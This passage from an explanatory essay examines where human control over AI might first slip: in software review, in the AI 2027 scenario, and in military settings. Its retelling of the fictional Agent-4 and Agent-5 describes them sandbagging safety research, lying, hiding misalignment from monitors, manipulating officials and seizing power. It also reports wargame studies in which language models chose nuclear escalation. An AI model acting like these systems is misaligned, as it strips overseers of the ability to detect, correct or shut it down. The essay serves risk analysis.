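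### Software, where AI does most of the work

Anthropic says AI writes over 80 per cent of its code, and Google puts its own figure at 75 per cent. Both companies counted their own code and sell AI coding tools, so they have an interest in reporting a high number. The figures don't show whether a person read the code before the company used it, so they could describe drafting, supervised action or something less supervised.

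*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at another company, a medium-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

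The firm reached the goal in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests, up from almost none. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
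| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment. Towards the end of the study, the firm also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Human supervision had decreased, and about a third of pull requests received no human review. Reviewers did not pay less attention to the AI's work than to other work. After the goal was set, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took around 20 per cent longer to pass once review began.

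None of this caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss many defects, as well as any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The firm's labels for AI-written work may also favour safer changes. The firm's target counted completed pull requests regardless of who had checked them, so a reviewer who looked only at that target would have seen a success.

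The study also qualifies the idea that work is handed over early when it is easy to check. New code can be tested quickly, but a colleague needs longer to read and understand it. AI spread quickly because its code was easy to test, and it then produced more than colleagues could review. The firm responded by having AI check AI's work, which Christiano expected to become necessary once AI was too capable for people to inspect. At this firm the reason was a shortage of reviewers' time, which can arise even if AI is no cleverer than the reviewers.

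Even within this firm, developers who adopted AI increased their output by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones. The smaller gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues can't tell whether age itself is the cause. If the pattern holds elsewhere, organisations that run on decades-old software will probably hand over their programming later than start-ups do.

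The firm was unusually favourable to AI, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues treat their estimates of the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. Evidence from one firm can't establish how far review has declined elsewhere, but it shows that a company can go from almost no AI-written changes to about 90 per cent in little more than two years. AI companies were among the early adopters, and they use some of their code to build the next AI systems.

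### Has any sector become dependent?

No figure here shows that a whole sector has reached the point where nobody could take over the work from AI. The software firm had not reached it, because nearly 250 of its developers had worked there throughout the study, including the months when AI wrote almost no code. They could presumably go back to writing code themselves at about half the pace. Code that nobody had read would be harder to take over, because they would first have to work out what it did. The firm would move closer to dependence on AI as that code accumulated and the experienced developers left.

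Automated trading is a harder case. No person can trade as fast as a program, so in one sense nobody could take over its job. But a bank can switch the program off and trade more slowly, giving up some profit. People depend on a machine, in the sense that matters for loss of control, only if it outperforms them and stopping it would deprive them of something they cannot do without.

There is even less evidence about government. The Census survey covers businesses outside farming and leaves out ministries, courts and police forces, so it can't show whether public administration is really handed over late. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI use reached 50 to 60 per cent among very large financial firms, but that figure does not distinguish a bank that drafts reports with AI from one that lets AI approve loans.

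Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would come closer, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. These would show where people had stopped reviewing what AI does, but a company could score high on both and still employ people able to do the work. The most direct test would be a drill in which an organisation switches off its AI for a week to see whether staff can keep essential services going.

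## Where does control slip in AI 2027?

In the gradual scenarios, AI spreads through offices, banks and ministries long before people lose control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster path, in which a company loses control of an AI system that no customer has yet used. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

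*AI 2027* has two endings, which split at a vote in October 2027. The team wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. At publication, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were somewhat later.

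### The race ending, step by step

The leading American AI company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps build the next. By January 2027, its Agent-2 model triples how fast the company improves its algorithms.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They copy the file in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. China has only about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI, and the stolen model helps it stay close behind the United States.

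OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, reasons by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next rather than writing in English, and researchers have to ask the model to translate them. The safety team catches it lying less often as training goes on, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work.

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Most of Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow area the graders could only reward answers that looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 pursues AI research and its own influence, and treats OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. It also deliberately does poor work on any safety research that might expose it.

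In AI 2027, two findings suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Detectors that look for thoughts of deception also go off repeatedly. But these detectors raise false alarms too, so the evidence does not prove misalignment. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more.

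In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little and the warning signs disappear, although the problem remains.

Agent-4's main task is to design its successor. In November it produces Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The committee is delighted with Agent-5's work and gives it more freedom. By December, it is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

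In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones, where governments waive the usual regulations and AI directs factory construction. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

The two AIs then propose a peace deal. In 2029, both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It inherits the aims of the two misaligned systems, though it is supposed to care about both nations. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

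### A failure in the company, a race and an army

In AI 2027, control first slips inside OpenBrain, by September 2027 at the latest. By then Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity, and its main monitor is the less capable Agent-3. Control arguably slips as early as April, when the safety team can no longer tell honesty from skilful lying. Both dates come before any military has used Agent-4. People can still shut Agent-4 down in September, so control can still be regained.

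The safety team proposes going back to Agent-3 and using it to build a more transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. The race with DeepCent is a reason not to do this, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Each week now brings what used to be a year of progress, so a two-month pause would give up more than eight years' worth.

The race is only part of the reason OpenBrain does not pause. In November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans support negotiations. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees, although a month earlier they had refused to pause because their lead was small. Weak evidence and the leaders' wish to believe that the retraining had worked also made it easy to continue. Pausing becomes harder still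 from November, because Agent-5 can anticipate which evidence would alarm the committee and make sure that it never appears.

In *AI 2027*, AI gets weapons because generals decide to provide them. The generals are uneasy about taking people out of the loop, but they expect China to do the same. This happens in 2028, after the date *AI 2027* gives for the point of no return. The factories may matter even more than the weapons. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building further capacity, and germs cause most of the deaths in the final attack. An AI that killed everyone in 2027 would have had nobody to repair its power stations, but by 2030 it has robots to do that.

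Calling *AI 2027* a military scenario therefore describes why people kept going and how AI gained physical force, but leaves out the first failure, in which a company failed to train and check its own product.

### Does the text support this reading?

The military is involved earlier than this summary suggests. The Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, and its senior officials take part in the October 2027 decision. In November the committee also lets Agent-5 help with weapons research and cyberattacks. The military therefore shares the blame for failing to correct Agent-4. But Agent-4 is already faulty when the officials decide what to do about it, and they would have faced the same choice even if OpenBrain had sold nothing to the military.

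The civilian side of the story is harder to dismiss. In mid-2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that the displaced workers are happy to be replaced. Tax revenue soars, politicians become generous, and the people who warned of disaster are ridiculed. A year later, leaders and managers are only going through the motions. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that it takes only about two years and a misaligned AI directs it.

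The civilian rollout of Agent-5 comes too late to be where control first slips. Before the rollout, in 2027, civilian society mostly resists AI development. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July, and people buy it, but 60 per cent of the public disapprove of the company. In October many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, but they fail because a small committee makes the decision. The rollout later removes this opposition, which makes the military buildup easier.

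The date of the point of no return is the weakest part of this reading. In December 2027 Agent-5 commands no robot army, and *AI 2027* says that it holds back from an open coup because humans could probably still "pull the plug". The changes over the next few months are mostly political. Officials come to depend so heavily on Agent-5's advice that losing it would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once.

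Whether that is enough depends on how much influence a very good adviser can gain. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong, because lobbyists do lose, and a government that discovered in April 2028 that its adviser had been lying would have had a strong motive to switch it off. If the government could still have switched it off, the irreversible step was the army's decision to take people out of the loop. In that case the military part of the story matters much more, though the first failure would still have happened at OpenBrain.

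### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so they have to send each other messages in English. Researchers also isolate earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its past research. Their lies contradict each other, which gives the company enough proof to shut Agent-4 down.

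OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. Safer-1 speeds up research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. To make up for this, the government shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. By early 2028 researchers have an aligned model, Safer-2, which they use to help build stronger ones.

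The arms race goes ahead anyway. The United States and China open special economic zones, and planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, sooner than in the race ending. The Pentagon gets the first robots. Humans still keep control of American AI because the system directing the buildup does what they want.

In China, DeepCent adopts a hasty safety method, and its next model is misaligned. That model persuades the government to trust it, enters the military, and secretly trades away China's interests in a deal with the American AI. Around 2030, a bloodless coup aided by drones topples the Chinese government. Both countries arm their AI, but only China, whose AI was already misaligned, loses control of it.

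This comparison supports placing the first failure at the developer, though it only shows how AI 2027 relates the causes to one another. The comparison is also less clear for China, where the state has brought the leading AI researchers into one collective, so there is little difference between "inside the company" and "inside the government".

In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of the AI, but only a very small group, the Oversight Committee, commands it. According to AI 2027, the committee could either give up that power or keep it for good. AI 2027 also acknowledges making optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers could align AI. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

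*AI 2027* recommends neither. A third scenario from the same team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the team wants its development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The plan mainly addresses the race that keeps people from correcting the failure. A company that did not fear its rivals would have time to look for the fault in its model, though it would still have to find it.

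### What the story assumes

| Assumption | What depends on it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Agent-4 and Agent-5 arrive within months of each other | People have years to examine each new model |
| A Chinese rival stays close | The committee fears that a pause will cost it the lead | A pause is cheaper, though leaders may still refuse one |
| Misalignment stays hidden | The case against Agent-4 remains circumstantial | The safety team can prove its case before the vote |
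| Industry can grow very fast | AI has a robot workforce by 2030 | AI depends on human workers for longer |

The company's failure depends on two assumptions, that AIs run the research and that their misalignment stays hidden. AI 2027 already allows for some limits on research speed. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, working at 50 times human speed, amount to about 15 million researchers, but they speed up progress only about 50-fold because OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power for their experiments.

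Whether misalignment stays hidden in AI 2027 depends partly on an engineering choice. If the AI that first automates research still reasons in English, and its written reasoning mostly reflects what it is doing, people will find misalignment much more easily. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this would make their story significantly different and more optimistic, and the slowdown ending relies on this change.

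AI 2027 bases its estimate of industrial growth on modern car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. It infers that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as fast. Today's world economy doubles roughly every 20 years. AI 2027 speeds this up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32, which gives a doubling time of seven or eight months. The United States currently builds about a million cars a month, and the zones would be producing robots at that rate in late 2028. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from other companies, and a robot economy would eventually have to make those too. AI 2027 acknowledges that such growth is hard to predict.

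### Objections about defence and slow adoption

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives AI extraordinary new means of attack but leaves human defences much as they are. By 2029 the scenario has cures for most diseases. Buterin would expect the same years to bring better air filtering and faster detection of new germs, making a biological attack much less likely to kill nearly everyone. He also expects people to have their own AI tools, which could help them resist manipulation.

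One reply is that somebody has to order and install the defences. In the race ending, politicians take advice from the AI that plans to attack them, and that AI also runs the most advanced factories. It could recommend a filter that does not work. This reply is weaker if people can still use independent AI systems. The scenario contains one capable rival, DeepCent's AI, which sees what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it, but several independent systems might not all do the same.

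Buterin's objection also concerns the last step more than the loss of control. If air filters saved half of humanity in 2030, the survivors would still not control the economy or the army. Good defences would help more if they existed by 2028, when people who could protect themselves might still refuse to hand over the army.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes could kill people. On this view, an army would want years of evidence before it relied on something like Agent-5.

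Their argument is a serious problem for the scenario's account of 2028. AI 2027 includes some delays, since procurement rules slow the Pentagon in 2026 and new medicines still wait for approval in 2028. Its main answer is that an arms race makes governments waive the rules. Governments have done this in wartime, and AI 2027 cites the car factories that switched to making tanks and planes in the Second World War. It is doubtful that a rumour of new Chinese weapons would have the same effect in peacetime, even if a very persuasive adviser spread it.

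Slow adoption matters much less for 2027. OpenBrain can use Agent-4 on its own research without any customers, and software developers have adopted AI faster than most, as they did at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that armies and hospitals will adopt AI slowly, but a company could still lose control of its own systems. If so, people would have longer to respond before the AI had any physical force.

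### How fast reality has moved compared with the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated in February that measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue, at around $20 billion a year, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than expected. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 per cent.

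The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the self-assessment averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent in February. The self-assessment also rated most of the descriptive predictions as on pace, but one important detail was wrong. AI 2027 had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the best American companies turned out to be within about two months of each other, which leaves a leading company even less time for a pause.

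These grades measure how well the scenario predicted the pace of events. Predictions for 2025 can't test whether an AI like Agent-4 would escape detection or how a committee would vote, because the scenario places those events in 2027.

The authors' timelines grew longer during 2025. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus took a later date from one of the authors as confirmation that people had been planning around a work of fiction. The timelines then shortened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's update that summer shortened the timelines slightly further.

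A larger change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had found AI's effect on research to be behind schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate of Anthropic's progress is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

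Lifland and colleagues now all expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the scenario, it arrives in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 appears.

The blogger thezvi is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and says he thinks some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. He also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

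## How could control slip inside the armed forces?

In *AI 2027*, generals arm an AI that is already misaligned. Other writers think humans could first lose control within the armed forces, even if the AI has no hidden aims when the military adopts it. Weapons might fight faster than commanders can follow, officers might approve recommendations they can't check, or a system that controls weapons might go wrong.

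In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger give one reason to expect dangerous AI to come from a military project. An AI that turned on its makers early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escape is easier for a small program focused on the outside world, while self-improvement takes a larger program and long periods of work on itself. An AI whose owners want it to gain power over others does not need to escape, and such owners are most likely to be military. The AI might wait to turn on them until they had won together.

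This argument explains why a military project might win if several groups tried to take over the world with AI. It is weaker evidence that armies will build the strongest AI. Turchin and Denkenberger observed that companies and universities were leading the field, and thought governments might seize civilian research once its military value became clear. If a government seized AI that was already faulty, control would have slipped first in the company that built it.

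In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list accidental use and loss of control among the dangers of military AI. They describe AI taking on command functions as well as influence over weapons. They argue that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human orders, would make wars more likely and more severe.

### Flash war: escalation faster than commanders can follow

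During the roughly 36-minute "flash crash" of 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in value. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) attributes the crash to automated trading programs that ran without enough oversight. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says only that unexpected behaviour by the programs made the crash worse. On either account, the programs reacted to one another too quickly for any trader to step in.

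Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American military policy on autonomous weapons. In Foreign Policy (2018) he warned that armies could stumble into a "flash war" in the same way. His later interview with 80,000 Hours describes how this might happen:

1. Some threats arrive too fast for people to handle, so a navy lets software fire on its own. Countries have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s.
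2. Rivals speed up to keep pace. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but made them faster.
3. Automation spreads from defending single ships to swarms of drones and missiles along a whole front. Commanders can change the general instructions, like a coach on the sidelines, but can't intervene in each exchange.
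4. The two sides' systems react to each other in ways that nobody could test beforehand, and the fighting grows before anyone can stop it.

After the crash, American stock markets introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. An exchange can do this because it controls trading for everyone. Nobody has that control over two countries at war, and if only one side's weapons pause, the other side's can keep firing. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, lists circuit breakers among the measures Scharre considers vital, but Scharre also says in the interview that he knows of no good way to call a timeout in a war. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas most share prices recovered the same afternoon and exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades.

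Physical war is slower than a stock market flash crash because weapons and troops have to cover distance. Scharre expects missiles to take perhaps 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of salvos to last several hours, and a ground invasion to take days or weeks. Governments would often have time to talk before the second salvo. Cyberwar is the exception, since Russian attacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. In an October 2025 interview, Scharre said large-scale war at machine speed might be 30 or 40 years away, and cyberwar at that speed much closer. In *AI 2027*, generals start taking people out of the loop in 2028.

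### Approving what nobody can check

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that commanders may come to rely on AI advice and carry it out with minimal deliberation, which would effectively leave the AI in charge. This kind of over-reliance is called automation bias.

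Control could slip even if officers are careful. Suppose a headquarters buys software that finds targets in satellite images, and analysts check every image at first. Then the army cuts the time between finding a target and firing from hours to minutes, as the US Army hopes to do, and the analysts can check only a sample. Later, AI also writes the intelligence summaries, so an officer who doubts a target has to judge it with information from the same system that proposed it. An officer who refuses has to explain the delay to a superior with little to cite except a feeling, so most officers approve the target.

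The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had more information to judge by. In September 1983, a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov distrusted the new equipment and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

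Petrov's judgement mattered, but so did having radar as a separate source of evidence. Scharre imagines an AI that combines all the available signs and reports a 70 per cent chance of attack. An officer in Petrov's position might then have no separate source to check the estimate against. The AI could offer an explanation, but this might not reflect how it had reached the figure. Testing the AI beforehand would also be hard, because there is no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to test it on.

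In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to file reports, so they supplied bogus data. Even if the system's calculations were sound, that data could have misled an officer who relied on them.

Automation bias is less of a problem where people can check the answer. An army can test software on a set of photographs to find out how often it mistakes a rake for a rifle. It is harder to determine whether a person with a rifle is an enemy, since civilians in some places carry guns to protect themselves from bandits. For nuclear warning, Scharre also suggests having AI make the best case that an alarm is false. The officer would then get a list of things to check, such as whether a training tape was left in the system, instead of a verdict to approve.

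*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the Lavender targeting system as an example of people setting acceptable thresholds instead of judging each case. But there is still little evidence about how officers treat AI advice. Rivera and colleagues cite over-reliance in other settings, and Scharre's example is drivers who trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much.

### Systems that hold force themselves

Turchin and Denkenberger think autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI, because a faulty planning or command system could do damage on a much larger scale. They describe five functions, each of which could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improved itself.

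| Function | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Planning strategy | The AI advises striking first because waiting looks like certain defeat |
| Directing drones, ships and other units | A wrong command spreads through the whole force |
| Warning of nuclear attack and retaliating | A false alarm is harder for people to recognise |
| Designing and making weapons | The weapons turn out far more destructive than anyone planned |
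| Running cyberweapons | An attack damages vital infrastructure or rewrites the goals of an enemy's AI |

In the civilian scenarios, an AI still has to gain coercive power after people lose control of it. A military AI can have that power from the start, but only in some functions. Systems that direct armed units, retaliate automatically or run cyberweapons can act without anyone's approval once switched on. Planning and warning systems affect events only when someone acts on their output, so their influence depends on how much officers trust them.

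Some of these failures are plain malfunctions, like the false alarm Petrov faced when a satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles. A misaligned system would be harder to deal with because it might pass every exercise and fail only when it had real weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect military use to shape an AI's aims. They argue that an AI that is better at violence than at negotiation will tend to solve problems by violence, and may go on preparing for possible enemies long after the original war. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which spent so much on its military that its promise of a better life for workers suffered. The comparison supports the general worry, but it is little evidence of whether training would produce such an AI.

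### What language models did in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing one day. Every turn, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

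All the models built up their armed forces, and none became significantly less aggressive over time. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. The figure was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The gap suggests safety training made a large difference, although Rivera and colleagues point out that people can remove such training fairly easily. All five models are now several generations old.

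*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each side led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, they assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

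At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning strikes on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 per cent of the games. The models differed considerably:

| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
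|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level of nuclear escalation and the game's accident rule raised it. Under this rule, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so its opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack.

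The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of its games.

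### How far these results reach

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A cautious model would tend to lose unless its opponent was cautious too. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, and one leader had a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles whichever country they led, which shows that the roles did not determine everything. But the main problem remains, because every model played under the same territory rule.

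Neither experiment had people play the same game, so neither can show that people would have been more careful. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The 95 per cent figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often AI would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear war. His finding about deadlines is more useful because it shows that a model can look restrained in one kind of test and behave very differently in another. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it.

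Neither experiment tested loss of control directly, because the models had full authority from the start and nobody tried to stop them. A government is still in control if it can ignore or replace an AI adviser, even a dangerous one that recommends nuclear strikes.

### From an accident to a lasting loss of control

Armies have recovered from accidents with automated weapons. American Patriot air defence systems killed people on their own side in 2003, but the army kept control of its missiles.

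A much worse accident could end in the same way. Imagine that two neighbouring navies let software direct their armed drones. Two drones collide, each side's software treats the collision as an attack, and 400 sailors die in twelve minutes. The governments talk, put the drones back under manual control and begin an inquiry. People have lost control for twelve minutes and then regained it. For the loss to last longer, at least one more thing has to go wrong:

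- **The order to stop has no effect.** The drones may have lost contact with their base, or a misaligned system may ignore the order.
- **Neither government dares to give it.** Each fears that the other's drones will stay on automatic. This could last for years, though a truce could end it.
- **Nobody can take over.** The navy has dismissed the crews who used to guard the coast, and training new ones would take too long.

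Even drones that ignore orders need fuel, ammunition and repairs. As long as these come from people, people can withhold them, and the drones will eventually stop, though perhaps after doing terrible damage. The loss of control would last only if AI also ran the supply chain, as it does with the robot factories in *AI 2027*.

Cyberweapons need much less support. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that the most urgent military danger comes from AI agents that carry out whole cyber operations on their own. Without being superintelligent, such an agent could copy itself, spread its work over many computers and keep spare copies of its data, so shutting down one machine would not stop it. The Conficker worm is a milder precedent. A task force had to fight several versions of it, all designed by people, whereas future malware might adapt by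 itself. Such malware could be nearly impossible to remove, but that alone would not give it control of an army.

A war that AI starts by accident could also be catastrophic without leaving AI in control of anything. After a nuclear exchange, the surviving governments might have no working AI. Preventing such a war is just as important as keeping AI under human control, but it is a different problem.

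### Would military discipline prevent it?

Armies have good reasons to resist this. They depend on obedience, so a weapon that ignored orders would be useless to them. They also have chains of command, equipment testing and decades of experience handling nuclear weapons. Scharre finds a strong belief among American officers that people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it for weapons in general. He thinks militaries are often very conservative about such changes, and expects them to be especially careful with AI that warns of attack.

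American policy requires human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle, and Britain and France have made similar statements. Scharre argues that a country has reason to keep this rule whatever its rivals do, because a rival's decision to automate nuclear launch wouldn't make it wiser to do the same.

A perfectly obedient AI system could still be dangerous, because a chain of command passes on mistaken orders as efficiently as correct ones and the system would carry them out. People can follow vague instructions such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war" because they understand roughly what their superiors want. Scharre is unsure that AI would understand the consequences as people do.

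Testing also has limits, because an army can't try out its systems against its actual enemy before a war the way a carmaker can try out a self-driving car on real roads. The enemy will look for weaknesses and keep its own software secret, so nobody can find out in advance how the two sides' systems will react to each other. Automatic missile defence has a long record, but that record offers limited reassurance because armed forces have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. Secrecy also makes promises hard to verify, since no government will let a rival examine the software in its nuclear command system as it might let inspectors count its missile silos.

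Discipline is most likely to work for nuclear launch, because leaders understand the danger and gain little from automating the decision. Armed forces get far more practice in cyberwar, where attacks happen all the time, and they can learn from their mistakes. But they also face the most pressure there to act before a person has time to check.

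## Do military-centred scenarios depend on a race between great powers?

Many officers want to keep people in the loop, so a military scenario needs a reason for them to give up that control, usually competition with a rival. In *AI 2027*, generals arm their AI because they expect China to do the same, and in Scharre's account of a flash war, each side automates to keep up with the other. Without a race between great powers, some of these scenarios lack that reason.

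### How AI becomes a matter of national survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, three scholars of international relations, described securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). First, somebody with authority, usually a political leader, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the nation. Then an audience, such as parliament or the voters, has to accept the claim, which may or may not be true. If the audience accepts it, the government can take measures that it could not otherwise justify, such as secrecy or suspending ordinary rules. For example, a minister might declare that a foreign-owned dam endangers the country, but she can't seize it unless parliament believes her.

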